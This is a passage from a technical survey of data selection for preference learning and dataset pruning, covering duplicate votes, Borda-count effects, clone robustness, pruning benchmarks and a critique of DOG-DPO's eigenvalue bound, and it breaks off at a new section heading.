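But repetition can also be an accident of how the data was collected. If one crowdworker asked the same question 90 times, or a script paraphrased one prompt 90 times, the 90 labels reflect a single judgement. If the other ten came from ten different people, counting each person once gives 1 vote for the short answer and 10 for the long one, and s becomes −ln 10, or about −2.3. The same pool can therefore support a strong preference for either answer, or no preference. This is a realistic worry, since a small group of crowdworkers supplied most of the comparisons in Anthropic's early project.

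Text embeddings can't show whether duplicates are independent judgments, but records of who labelled each pair and how the prompts were collected often can. Without such records, a developer either removes duplicates on the assumption that repetition means nothing or keeps them on the assumption that every copy is an independent judgment.

Matching users' votes exactly may still be the wrong target. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. If the information reduces the benefit to each of these users by 1 unit but gives 10 units to each of the other 20 percent, its average benefit is 1.2 units, yet it loses the vote 80 to 20. Keeping one vote from each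 side would make the model neutral about including the information. That is better for low-income students, but only by luck, because the method would do the same for a minority with a trivial or harmful preference.

### When the mix of comparisons matters

The 90–10 example changes the share of votes within one comparison. Selection can also change how often one comparison appears in the pool relative to another. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows exactly when this matters. Apart from a constant, the expected Bradley–Terry loss is an average of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between each comparison's actual vote share and the model's prediction, weighted by how often the comparison appears in the data.

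If some reward function matches every vote share, all the mismatches can be zero at once, so the weights don't affect the target. D-optimal design relies on this when it changes the mix of comparisons. If no reward function matches every vote share, some error is unavoidable, and the weights determine how it is divided among the comparisons.

For example, suppose annotators prefer response A to B 55 percent of the time, A to C 60 percent, and B to C 90 percent. A Bradley–Terry model would need A to beat C 92 percent of the time, so no rewards fit all three figures. The best fit depends on the mix:

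| A–B, A–C and B–C comparisons | Model's probability that A beats B | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|
| 5 : 1 : 1 | 52% | A |
| 3 : 1 : 1 | 50% | A and B tie |
| 1 : 1 : 1 | 43% | B |

With unlimited data, A ranks highest if the pool has the first mix, but B ranks highest if a diversity method evens out the three kinds of comparison. The annotators' preferences are the same in both cases, and a majority prefers A to both alternatives.

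Such figures can arise even when annotators share the same values, because some differences are harder to notice than others, as Xing (2026) argues in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*. If C is fluent but subtly wrong, annotators may often miss its flaw when they compare it with A but notice it when they compare it with B. Xing gives a similar example in which the majority is right about every pair but the fitted reward still ranks the second-best item first. Xing also found that human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare language models, contained inconsistencies that exceeded sampling noise and that no single score per model could represent. The condition that would make the mix harmless therefore fails in at least one large collection of real votes.

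### Preference learning as Borda count

If every pair of responses is equally common and each response can have any reward, there is a simple rule for which one comes out on top. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the learned rewards rank responses by Borda count, a voting rule that here amounts to the average probability of beating another response. The reasoning has three steps:

1. At the minimum of the loss, a small change to one response's reward makes no difference. This happens when the average win rate that the model predicts for the response equals its actual average win rate.
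2. The predicted average win rate rises with the response's reward.
3. Ranking responses by reward is therefore the same as ranking them by their actual average win rate.

In the example, A wins 57.5 percent of its comparisons on average and B wins 67.5 percent, so B ranks first.

Borda count has some merit as a way to combine opinions because it favours widely acceptable responses. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that it ranks responses by average benefit if the variation between annotators has the same distribution for every response and is independent across responses. The Pell Grant case violates this condition because opinions vary far more about the grant information than about most other advice. They also proved that no deterministic method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

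A response's average win rate depends on its opponents. Halpern and colleagues therefore define the Borda score relative to the distribution the candidate responses come from. Selecting a more varied set of responses changes that distribution and therefore the ranking.

### Near-duplicate responses

Voting theorists have long known that Borda count is sensitive to clones, candidates that are nearly identical to one another. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, show that preference learning has the same weakness. In their example, 40 percent of annotators rank three responses a, b, c, 30 percent rank them c, a, b, and 30 percent rank them b, c, a. With some random noise in the choices, a beats b 64 percent of the time, b beats c 64 percent, and c beats a 55 percent. Now add an exact copy of c:

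| Response | Average win rate | With a copy of c |
|---|---|---|
| a | 53% | 51% |
| b | 50% | 53% |
| c | 47% | 48% |

The averages count a comparison of a response with itself as half a win. The copy adds an opponent that b usually beats and a usually loses to, so b overtakes a. Language models often produce many versions of the same answer, so the number of copies may depend more on the model that generated them than on people's preferences.

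Procaccia and colleagues propose an axiom called robustness to approximate clones. For any set of responses and any tolerance δ, there must be a distance ε such that, if a response is added within ε of an existing one, the two receive rewards within δ of each other and no existing reward changes by more than δ. Standard training violates this axiom, as the example shows. Merging identical responses before training solves the problem for exact copies, but not for paraphrases. If responses within a similarity cutoff were merged as well, a response just inside the cutoff would add nothing, while one just outside would count in full.

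Their remedy keeps all the responses and weights each one by the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other observed response. A comparison between two responses then counts in proportion to the product of their weights. For example, if the space is a unit square with responses at the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), their weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a response at (0.9, 1), close to the third, takes over most of the third's region. The new response gets a weight of 0.395 and the third drops to 0.025, while the first two change only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. In the voting example, if a, b and c each start with a third of the space, c and its copy get a sixth each, and a returns to first place with 53 percent.

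The proof that this method satisfies the axiom assumes that each annotator's rewards change smoothly with distance in the embedding and that the vote share for every pair of responses matches the population's. The theorem doesn't state how small ε must be.

Procaccia and colleagues also tested the method on a single prompt, "Describe Paris". A language model wrote the descriptions and played three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. After standard training, descriptions of romance had the highest average reward, but when near-copies were added, descriptions of art did. When training used the method's weights, adding the near-copies barely changed the rewards. The researchers designed the case to show the problem, and they note that it isn't evidence of how common such near-copies are in practice.

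### How far the remedy is a diversity guarantee

The weighted method of Procaccia and colleagues treats near-duplicates as redundant, as diversity methods do. Like a coreset, it assigns every point to its nearest example, but it assigns all possible responses, while a coreset assigns only those in the pool. If someone adds ten copies of a response to the pool, a coreset gives that response's representative more weight so that the subset still matches the pool, whereas under the weighted method the copies share a nearly fixed weight. Procaccia and colleagues show that the weighted loss approximates the loss on a dataset containing every possible response, spread evenly over the space.

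Whether that target is good depends on the space. As Halpern and colleagues point out, the guarantee holds only relative to a chosen embedding, distance and reference space. For the Paris test, Procaccia and colleagues used a high-dimensional cube, much of which may not correspond to sensible text. An isolated response can receive a large weight because it has a large region to itself, which is the same problem k-center selection has with outliers. The smoothness assumption is also a problem, because two answers that differ only by the word "not" may be close in the embedding and split one region's weight as if they were paraphrases.

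The guarantee also doesn't support discarding votes. The weights change how much each comparison counts, but not the vote share within it. In the 90–10 example, if all the pairs compare the same two answers, the weighted fit still gives a reward difference of about 2.2, ignoring a small penalty on large rewards. If a developer keeps only one pair favoring each answer, the vote share becomes 50 percent, which violates the assumption that vote shares match the population's.

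In practice, pairs often contain two newly written responses, so each comparison gets only one vote. Procaccia and colleagues suggest clustering similar responses and pooling their votes. A developer could apply this to data selection by choosing varied clusters without looking at the labels, then keeping the vote totals within each chosen cluster. This would preserve the 90–10 split, but it would still change the mix of comparisons, and therefore the target if no reward function fits them all.

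### Keeping the pairs on which criteria agree

Another approach is to remove conflict from the data. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, consider pools in which each label reflects one criterion, such as helpfulness or truthfulness. They score each pair by its preference divergence, or PD:

PD = − sum over the other criteria of (reward of the preferred response − reward of the rejected one)

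Suppose one response in a pair is labelled as more helpful. Two of the other three criteria also favour that response, by 0.5 and 0.4, and the third favours the other response by 0.1. The PD is −0.8, which indicates broad agreement. The method trains a small reward model for each criterion to estimate these differences, then keeps the pairs with the most negative PD.

The preprint *Beyond Single* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) starts from the goal of maximising the equal-weight average of all κ criteria and derives a loss of −log σ(κm + PD) for each pair, where m is the DPO margin. It then proves upper and lower bounds on this loss, averaged over the whole pool, for a model trained only on the subset. Choosing the pairs with the most negative PD minimises both bounds.

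That is weaker than minimising the loss. The bounds contain constants that describe the trained model, such as its smallest and largest margins on the selected pairs. The proof holds these constants fixed as pairs are swapped in and out, although they could change with the subset. It also assumes that the trained model orders every selected pair correctly. Another subset could therefore lead to a lower loss. Even the lowest possible loss would show only that the model fits the average of the criteria well. That average is the right goal only if the criteria deserve equal weight and a high score on one can make up for a low score on another.

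Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on versions of UltraFeedback with four criteria. In the version with the most conflict, training on the selected 30 percent of the pairs gave a length-controlled win rate of 24.7 percent on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 18.8 percent for a random 30 percent, 16.4 percent for all the pairs, and 22.2 percent for all the pairs relabelled by the average of the four scores. Training on the 30 percent with the highest PD gave 12.5 percent, which is lower than the model's 14.0 percent before preference training.

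However, every pair in this test contained the response with the best average score, so a label that favoured the other response was wrong by that average. The test therefore couldn't show what happens when one criterion should override the rest. Suppose a label favours a truthful answer, but the other three criteria each favour a smoother, false one by 0.3. The PD is then +0.9, and the method would probably drop the pair.

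Safety data contains many such conflicts, because a refusal is usually less helpful than compliance. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on HH-RLHF, which has separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, and tested them on jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers. The model trained on helpfulness labels preferred the harmful response for 52 percent of the prompts, compared with 4 percent for the model trained on harmlessness labels and 25 percent for the model trained on both. A method that keeps only pairs on which the two criteria agree might remove the examples that show when harmlessness should take priority.

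### Outliers and quality

Unlike preference divergence, which favours consensus, a pure diversity score favours unusual examples. In *DIVE*, Qin, Liu and Liu (2025) had a language model solve maths problems repeatedly and learn from pairs of its own correct and incorrect solutions. They used a greedy algorithm to select varied solutions, and observed that selecting for diversity alone could make the model less accurate. They suspected that the algorithm was picking low-quality outliers, but reported no test of this.

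To solve this, they removed extreme outliers in the embedding space before selecting for diversity. They tested the method on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, sampling 50 solutions per problem. A measure of variety in the wording of correct solutions was 0.44, compared with 0.31 for ordinary training. Accuracy was about the same, at 71.6 percent compared with 71.8.

An outlier filter like this suits maths because the final answer can be used to check whether a solution is correct. Removing an unusual but valid solution does little harm if many ordinary ones remain. In preference data, however, an outlier may be the only example of a rare danger or an uncommon view. If one pair in 100 favours the longer answer, an outlier filter might delete it, while a diversity score could give it as much influence as the other 99 combined.

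### Minority views and labelling mistakes

To select data well, developers need to know whether an unusual label is a mistake. Many decide by majority vote, which treats every minority label as noise, as Halpern and colleagues note. This is a poor default, given the evidence in *Diverging Preferences* that most disagreements between annotators come from differing tastes. But keeping every rare label is no better, since some are mistakes.

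The pool alone can't always provide the answer. A 90–10 split would result if 10 percent of people truly prefer long answers, or if everyone prefers short ones and presses the wrong button 10 percent of the time. With one anonymous vote per person, the two cases produce the same data, so no selection rule can tell them apart. But suppose 100 people each answer the question twice:

| | Short both times | One of each | Long both times |
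|---|---|---|---|
| Ten people prefer long answers | 90 | 0 | 10 |
| Everyone prefers short answers, with 10% mistakes | 81 | 18 | 1 |

Halpern and colleagues report that one comparison per annotator can't distinguish an indifferent population from one evenly split between strong opposing views, but that two can under certain conditions.

In practice the patterns would be less clear, since people's tastes vary from day to day and someone who misreads the instructions may make the same mistake twice. Comparing each person's answers across questions also helps distinguish mistakes from stable tastes. If 10 of 100 people choose the long answer on each of two similar questions, about one person would choose it both times if the choices were independent mistakes, but up to ten would if they reflected a stable taste for long answers. This comparison requires annotator identities, which many public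 datasets leave out.

Even without identities, a developer can find out where the text fails to explain the labels. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that predict a range of rewards for each response instead of a single number, then measured how much of the variation in reward the text explains. In one version, the share was 89 percent for the helpfulness labels and 77 percent for the harmlessness labels, but only 53 percent for the two combined. A low share is a useful warning, but it doesn't identify the cause, which could be different people, different instructions or error.

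The minority may also be right. If a response contains a subtle factual error, ten careful annotators might notice it while ninety others miss it. Xing shows that when annotators give a difference half as much attention, detecting which response is better takes about four times as many labels. If a misleading feature such as length or confidence sways the majority, more labels of the same kind won't help. Giving annotators more time, or asking an expert to check a sample of the split votes, would then be a better use of the budget. In a separate study of visual comparisons, Xing found that response times carried information about the size of a difference that was missing from the labels, so recording how long annotators take could help decide which votes to check.

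## Data pruning experiments in vision and instruction tuning

Researchers have long tested subset selection on image classification. It is an easier test than preference data, which contains conflicting votes, because each image usually has one agreed label.

The 63 percent bound applies to a selection objective, the k-center bound to the loss on the pool, and CRAIG's theory to the distance between two sets of parameters. None of these is a guarantee about test accuracy. But there is little reason to use these methods unless their subsets train better models than random subsets of the same size. Experiments can test both this and whether selection is worth the time it takes.

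### Failures at high pruning rates

Many pruning methods for neural networks don't aim for diversity. They give each example a difficulty score and keep the hardest, on the theory that easy examples are redundant. One popular choice is the forgetting score, which counts how often a network classifies an image correctly during training and later gets it wrong. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Coverage-centric Coreset Selection for High Pruning Rates*, tested it on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes. The table gives the accuracy of the trained network in percent:

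| Share of images removed | 30% | 50% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 94.3 | 93.4 | 90.9 | 88.0 | 79.0 |
| Hardest first | 95.4 | 95.3 | 90.6 | 62.7 | 34.0 |
| Zheng and colleagues' remedy | 95.4 | 95.0 | 93.0 | 90.9 | 85.7 |

They blamed the collapse on poor coverage. Easy images tend to lie in crowded regions, and a small subset of the hardest images includes almost no images from those regions. They measured coverage by the mean distance from a test image to the nearest selected one, which is similar to the distance in Equilbey's improved version of the k-center bound. With 90 percent of the images removed, this distance was 0.631 for the hardest images and 0.589 for a random subset.

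However, their own figures show that distance can't be the whole explanation. With 80 percent removed, the hardest-first subset had a mean distance of 0.580, which is slightly better coverage than the random subset with 90 percent removed. It also had twice as many images, yet its accuracy was 63 percent, compared with 79 percent for the random subset. One possible reason is that mislabelled images often get high difficulty scores, and the distance between images doesn't reflect wrong labels.

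The remedy discards the hardest images, divides the rest into 50 ranges of difficulty, and gives each range an equal share of the budget where it has enough images. With 90 percent of the images removed, the two steps together gave 85.7 percent accuracy, compared with 80.6 percent for discarding alone and 59.4 percent for the ranges alone. The best share of the pool to discard varied from zero to half, depending on the dataset and pruning rate. Zheng and colleagues found it by trying several values, which adds to the computation needed for selection.

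Sorscher and colleagues found in 2022 that the best pruning strategy depends on how much data there is. Zheng and colleagues report that when data is scarce, discarding hard examples works better than discarding easy ones.

A larger pool doesn't necessarily fix hardest-first selection. Ayed and Hayou (2023), in *Data pruning and neural scaling laws*, studied methods that score each example separately and keep a fixed fraction with the best scores. As the pool grows, these methods continue to exclude the same regions of the data. The main theorem covers binary classification with a flexible enough model, where the score depends on the label and some inputs can have either label. If the fraction kept is small enough, the trained model remains worse than one trained on a random subset, even with unlimited data.

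In the earlier pool of 90 votes for a short answer and 10 for a long one, for example, a model that has learned the split gives the minority votes the highest loss. If a developer keeps only the ten votes with the highest loss, all of them favour the long answer, and training on them reverses the majority's preference.

Ayed and Hayou suggest filling part of the kept subset with a random draw from the discarded examples, weighted to make up for the ones still missing. Suppose a developer keeps 10 percent of the pool and uses a tenth of that for the random draw. Then 1 percent of the pool has to represent 91 percent of it, so each randomly drawn example needs a weight of 91. The method provably recovers the right target as the pool grows, but it doesn't always beat random pruning in practice.

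These theorems don't cover facility location, k-center selection or determinantal point processes, because in those methods an example's value depends on the rest of the subset. But those methods also change the mix of the data, and they have the same problem if the developer trains without weighting the examples.

### Charging for selection time

Comparisons at a fixed subset size leave out the time it takes to select the subset. Liu and Han (2026), in *Are Coreset Selection Methods Worth Their Cost?*, counted selection time as part of training time. They compared 11 selection methods on four image datasets, the largest of which was ImageNet-1K with 1.28 million images. They released 1,674 runs and estimated all running times from timing tests on one machine.

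On CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 images in 200 classes, they set eight time budgets each. For every budget, each method could use its best tested combination of subset size and number of epochs. The competition included three simple strategies:

- training on a random subset with equal numbers from each class
- drawing a new random subset for every epoch
- training on all the data for fewer epochs

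Simple strategies performed best at all sixteen budgets. Full-data training was best at eight, repeated random sampling at six, and class-balanced random sampling at two. They beat the best selection method that fit the budget by 0.2 to 7.1 percentage points.

The sixteen results are not independent, because some budgets are nearly identical and have the same winning run. The closest results also depend on the compute estimates. When Liu and Han randomly varied each estimate by up to 10 percent, a selection method won at least one budget in 17 percent of trials on CIFAR-10 and 9 percent on Tiny ImageNet. However, they counted no compute for selection by three methods they hadn't timed, which favoured those methods.

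On ImageNet, they compared strategies that took about 17 hours in total:

| Strategy | Share of data | Epochs | Hours of selection | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All data, fewer epochs | 100% | 44 | 0 | 66.17% |
| Class-balanced random | 70% | 63 | 0 | 65.83% |
| Herding | 50% | 59 | 5.5 | 64.12% |
| k-center (one run) | 50% | 62 | 5.0 | 63.87% |

Herding picks examples so that their average features match those of the pool. Moser and colleagues warn in their coreset survey that this can miss finer structure, such as separate clusters. With a budget of about 10 hours, Herding fell further behind full-data training, scoring 59.94 percent against 64.77 percent.

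Herding requires a trained network and the features of the whole pool before it can discard any images. On the four datasets, this fixed preparation made up 95 to 99.8 percent of its selection time, so choosing a smaller subset saved almost no time.

Even when Liu and Han counted Herding's selection time as zero, simple strategies outperformed it at all sixteen budgets. A small subset contains limited information, however long the network trains on it. After 400 epochs on a tenth of CIFAR-10, Herding reached 74.4 percent accuracy, more than 16 points below what full-data training achieved in a comparable time.

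Selection makes more sense when a developer trains many models on the same subset and runs the selection only once. A random subset saves as much training time, though, so the selected subset has to produce a more accurate model. In one test, Liu and Han used a small network to select a tenth of the data and trained a larger network on it. With Herding, the larger network scored 5.1 points higher than with random selection on Tiny ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 it gained 2.0 points, slightly less than the 2.2 points gained by simply balancing the classes.

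### Rankings at a fixed subset size

Some methods beat random sampling if we ignore the compute used for selection. Herding performed best on Tiny ImageNet with 5 and 10 percent of the data, and on ImageNet with 10 percent. The forgetting score often performed best when the subset was at least half the pool, which fits the earlier evidence that hard examples help when data is plentiful.

At 10 percent of Tiny ImageNet, Herding beat random sampling by 3.9 points. Random sampling could close that gap by using about 14 percent of the pool, and the time Herding spends on selection would be enough to train on a random subset of 30 percent.

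Selecting the hardest examples first again did much worse than random selection. EL2N scores an image by the distance between the network's predicted probabilities and the correct label. When scores were computed after one epoch, training on the highest-scoring 5 percent of CIFAR-10 gave 15 percent accuracy, compared with 10 percent for guessing. The worst of 30 random subsets gave 55.5 percent. Computing the scores after 20 epochs raised accuracy to 32 percent, still 30 points below random selection.

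Several methods with guarantees also did worse than random sampling. The table shows average ranks among the 11 methods on Tiny ImageNet, where 1 is best, for two network architectures:

| Method | Related guarantee | ResNet-18 | ViT-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herding | None of those discussed here | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Random | Unbiased estimate of the pool's loss | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| GraphCut | 63 percent bound, if monotone | 5.0 | 4.3 |
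| k-center | Covering radius | 7.1 | 10.1 |
| GradMatch | Gradient error | 9.6 | 7.2 |
| CRAIG | Gradient error | 10.6 | 6.9 |

GraphCut is a submodular score that rewards similarity to the pool and penalises similarity within the subset. GradMatch uses orthogonal matching pursuit, as TAGCOS does. Of the four methods with selection guarantees, only GraphCut ever ranked above random sampling, and the margin was small.

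Older rankings of selection methods may be less reliable because of faulty code. Liu and Han fixed nine errors in DeepCore, a widely used library of these methods. Six made the code crash or run out of memory, and three affected accuracy. The library's version of Herding picked the point farthest from its target instead of the nearest, and fixing this raised its accuracy on a tenth of CIFAR-10 from 66.4 to 72.2 percent. The library also applied GraphCut's penalty to the wrong term and dropped the weights that CRAIG and GradMatch assign to their examples. Even with the weights restored, CRAIG and GradMatch still ranked near the bottom on ResNet-18.

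The Herding error may explain why two papers report opposite results for the method, though neither establishes the cause. In their SubZeroCore experiments, Moser and colleagues followed DeepCore's training protocol and found Herding by far the worst method on a tenth of ImageNet, with 29.2 percent accuracy. Herding came first at that size in Liu and Han's corrected runs.

### Why the guarantees don't predict the rankings

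There are three possible reasons for a mismatch between theory and experiment, and each suggests a different response.

CRAIG's convergence theorem requires a strongly convex loss, which deep networks lack. Mirzasoleiman and colleagues reselected the subset during training, whereas Liu and Han selected it only once, using gradients from a network they then discarded, and trained a new network from scratch. Even a perfect match between the subset's gradient and the pool's would apply to the discarded network, not the new one. Liu and Han's poor results therefore don't contradict the theorem, but they are a good reason not to use the method this way.

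The bound may also be too loose to rank methods. Equilbey's tests found this problem with the k-center bound and showed that a small radius can come from choosing unusual examples. Liu and Han measured how far each selected ImageNet image was from the average of its class. When 5 percent of the data was selected, 48 percent of k-center's choices were among the fifth of their class farthest from that average, compared with an expected 20 percent for random sampling.

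Submodular objectives have a similar problem. SubZeroCore is a version of facility location that gives less weight to images in unusually sparse or dense regions. Greedy selection has the same 63 percent guarantee for SubZeroCore as for ordinary facility location. On a tenth of ImageNet, Moser and colleagues got 54.0 percent accuracy with SubZeroCore and 52.5 with ordinary facility location, compared with 48.1 for k-center and 55.3 for the forgetting score. On half of ImageNet, k-center did better than the forgetting score, 66.0 percent to 65.1. A developer can't use the guarantee to decide which objective to choose at a given subset size, and has to compare them by experiment.

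Finally, the theory may leave out the time that selection takes. Liu and Han's figures imply that training on a tenth of Tiny ImageNet took about a third of the full training time, rather than a tenth, once they included Herding's selection. Across 54 combinations of method, dataset and subset size, selection always took longer than random sampling. It gave lower accuracy in 34 of them and improved accuracy by more than one point in only nine. Scanning less of the pool could help. When Herding scanned a random half of Tiny ImageNet, it kept 92 percent of its advantage over random sampling for a 5 percent subset, and 73 percent for a 10 percent subset.

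This last objection is strongest for data that already has labels. A developer who is still deciding which pairs to send to annotators cannot train on the full pool for fewer epochs without first paying to label all of it. An hour of selection might then cost little compared with the human work it saves, but it would still have to reduce the number of labels needed compared with random sampling.

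### Accuracy on the worst group

Average accuracy can hide failures on small groups, and preventing those failures is one of the main arguments for coverage. Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, tested selection methods on ten datasets with misleading patterns. In one of them, Waterbirds, 95 percent of the water birds in the training set appear against water and 95 percent of the land birds against land. A network can do well on average by relying on the background, but it then fails on water birds photographed on land.

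The table shows worst-group accuracy, in percent, after training on 40 percent of the data. CivilComments and MultiNLI are text datasets, and the other two are image datasets.

| Dataset | Random | Hardest first (EL2N) | Easiest first (EL2N) | Farthest from cluster centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 58.2 | 74.6 | 30.2 | 50.9 |
| CelebA hair | 58.9 | 38.3 | 79.0 | 41.7 |
| CivilComments | 77.4 | 63.0 | 43.2 | 77.8 |
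| MultiNLI | 60.5 | 46.0 | 46.0 | 55.2 |

Hardest-first selection beat random sampling on six of the ten datasets, tied on one and lost on three, including both text datasets. The rule in the last column uses embeddings to favour examples far from the centre of their cluster. It beat random sampling on only two datasets, tied on one and lost on seven.

The second result weakens the case for worst-case coverage. On the more realistic datasets, distance in the embedding was a poor predictor of whether an example belonged to a minority group, even after Dharmasiri and colleagues fine-tuned the embedding. A rare group need not be isolated, since a water bird on land, for example, may resemble many land birds. They tested a different rule from k-center selection, but k-center relies on the same kind of distance.

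Balancing the groups doesn't always prevent low accuracy on the worst group. Dharmasiri and colleagues built small subsets with the same group proportions but different examples. Worst-group accuracy was similar or lower when they chose the hardest examples from each group instead of choosing at random within each group. They also warn that models trained on very small subsets can have high average accuracy but do badly on the worst group.

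Developers can do better if they know the groups. With 40 percent of Waterbirds, random sampling balanced by group reached 83.3 percent on the worst group, above every selection rule in the table. *DRoP* (2024), a method by Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe, sets a separate quota for each class. With half of CIFAR-100 removed, DRoP raised accuracy on the worst class from 35.8 to 45.4 percent and lowered average performance by less than 6 percent. Similar quotas for preference data could cover dangerous requests, but only the kinds developers already know about.

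### Instruction tuning

Instruction tuning, which is supervised fine-tuning on instruction data, is closer to preference training than image classification is. *Chasing Random* (Diddee and Ippolito, 2024) compared popular selection methods across several datasets, budgets and benchmarks, and found that here too they often failed to beat random sampling consistently. Selection could also cost more than fine-tuning on the full dataset.

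In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) selected 10,000 examples for each of seven tasks from a pool of 5.8 million, then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on them. Random sampling, balanced across the pool's sources, averaged 41.1. Choosing the examples with the highest loss averaged 30.4, a failure much like that of hardest-first selection on images. A method called RDS+ did clearly better than random sampling, averaging 50.5.

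RDS+ selects training examples for similarity to the target task, not for diversity. It starts with tens to hundreds of sample questions from that task and picks the examples most similar to them, as measured by the hidden states of the model the developer plans to train. Picking for each question in turn gives some variety, but the main advantage of RDS+ is that the model's intended use guides the selection. A larger pool therefore helped it find better matches, while several other methods got worse as the pool grew. With only 200,000 examples to choose from, RDS+ scored 46.4.

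Whether RDS+ is worth the computation depends on how many examples are selected. Ivison and colleagues use the estimate that running a model on a token takes a third as much computation as training on it. They trained for two epochs, so scanning a pool takes a sixth as much computation as training on it. If all examples have the same length, scanning 5.8 million takes as much computation as training on 967,000. That is 97 times the computation needed to train on a subset of 10,000, but only 39 percent of that needed to train on 2.5 million. Consistent with this, Ivison and colleagues report that RDS+ beat random sampling by two points on average, with less total computation, when they selected hundreds of thousands to millions of examples.

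The best evidence here on diversity itself comes from *Data-DPO* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Despite its name, the method selects supervised data, namely questions about images with written answers. It uses the DPO loss to learn a score for how strongly a model responds to each training example after one training step. It adds this score to a quality rating from another model and a diversity score that is higher for examples less similar to those already selected.

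Sun and colleagues tested each combination on a tenth of Vision-Flan, a set of about 186,000 examples. A score of 100 equals the performance of full-data training:

| Selection by | Score |
|---|---|
| Random | 95.30 |
| Diversity | 95.12 |
| Quality | 98.96 |
| Model response | 92.33 |
| Quality and diversity | 100.21 |
| Model response and diversity | 99.26 |
| Model response and quality | 93.25 |
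| All three | 102.63 |

Selecting by diversity alone, which is close to k-center selection, did no better than random sampling. Diversity helped much more when combined with the model's response, raising the score by almost 7 points. Sun and colleagues explain that selecting by the response score alone tends to yield examples from a narrow, easy region. Diversity corrects this bias, which a random subset doesn't have, much as Zheng and colleagues' remedy corrected hardest-first selection.

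The smaller differences in the table may be noise. Random sampling's score rose from 92.96 with 5 percent of the data to 95.30 with 10 percent, then fell to 93.82 with 15 percent, although more data should help. Using a different model to rate quality lowered the full method's score from 102.63 to 100.53. Adding diversity to quality raised the score by 1.25 points, which is less than any of these changes.

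## Selection experiments on preference data

Experiments on image and instruction data give only indirect evidence about how selection will work in preference training. DOG-DPO (Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) is a more direct test because it applies a determinant score to labelled preference pairs. The paper also states a mathematical proposition, and its experiments include a random baseline and a version of the method without the diversity term.

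### How DOG-DPO chooses pairs

The pool combines five safety datasets with 259,000 pairs in total. The largest, an English version of CValues, supplies half of them, and the smallest fewer than 6,000. The method has four steps:

1. Compute the difference vector z of every pair.
2. In the largest dataset, find the 50 directions along which z varies most. These are the anchor directions. In each other dataset, find the main directions of variation that the anchor directions miss, called residual directions.
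3. Describe each pair by a feature vector φ, which lists the squares of its components along these directions. Shrink the residual features of pairs that are untypical of their dataset.
4. Repeatedly add the pair with the highest value of θq + (1 − θ) × (gain in log det(L + εI)).

Here q is the length of φ, which Zhang and colleagues call quality, θ is 0.1, and ε is a small constant. The entry of L for pairs i and j is

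L_ij = q_i q_j exp(−‖φ_i − φ_j‖² / 2s²)

The determinant therefore rewards strong features as well as variety. Two unrelated pairs, each with a quality of 1, have a determinant of 1. Two near-duplicates with a similarity of 0.9, each with a quality of 2, have a determinant of 4 × 4 × 0.19 = 3.04, so the method would favor the near-duplicates.

Squaring also hides which response the label favours, since z and −z have the same anchor features. If two annotators label the same pair in opposite ways, the method treats the two examples as near-duplicates and tends to keep only one. This avoids the artificial tie that a distance between difference vectors can create, but the method cannot determine which label is right.

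The residual directions are supposed to preserve what is specific to the smaller datasets. But the typicality weight is e^(−D/2), where D is a squared distance from the dataset's average. D grows with the number of directions and averages about 10 with ten residual directions, so a typical weight is below 1 percent. Zhang and colleagues note that the weight pushes most pairs towards zero. The smaller datasets may therefore have much less influence on the selection than intended.

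### What the proposition bounds

Let L_S be the part of L that belongs to the k selected pairs. The main inequality in DOG-DPO's Proposition 1 is

smallest eigenvalue of L_S ≥ det(L_S) / (largest eigenvalue of L_S)^(k − 1)

The proof uses the fact that the determinant is the product of all k eigenvalues, none of which exceeds the largest. An eigenvalue near zero means that some selected pairs are nearly redundant, so Zhang and colleagues argue that raising the determinant protects the worst-covered direction, as long as the largest eigenvalue changes little.

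The inequality is correct, but it weakens exponentially as the subset grows. Suppose half the eigenvalues are 1.5 and the other half are 0.5, so the smallest is always 0.5:

| Selected pairs | Lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.006 |
| 100 | 2 × 10⁻²⁴ |
| 30,000 | about 10⁻⁷¹⁵⁷ |

An appendix to the paper states the inequality for a different matrix, with the number of features as the exponent instead of k. This exponent would be far smaller, but DOG-DPO doesn't maximise that matrix's determinant.

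A large smallest eigenvalue wouldn't ensure coverage of all directions either. Suppose three pairs have difference vectors (1, 0), (√5, 0) and (3, 0). Their features are (1, 0), (5, 0) and (9, 0), which are far apart if s = 1. The determinant of L_S is about 2,025 and its smallest eigenvalue is about 1, yet no pair gives any information about the second direction. For the same pairs, the information matrix used in D-optimal design, the sum of zzᵀ, has a determinant of zero. Zhang and colleagues cite D-optimal design as the source of their criterion, but the criterion no longer follows from it once they use the exponential kernel.

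The proposition therefore supports only part of the first claim in the chain, that the subset scores well on its selection objective. It doesn't cover the loss, the trained model or the model's answers. The 63 percent guarantee may not apply, because Zhang and colleagues describe the log-determinant as submodular but don't show that it is monotone.

### Robustness with a ninth of the data

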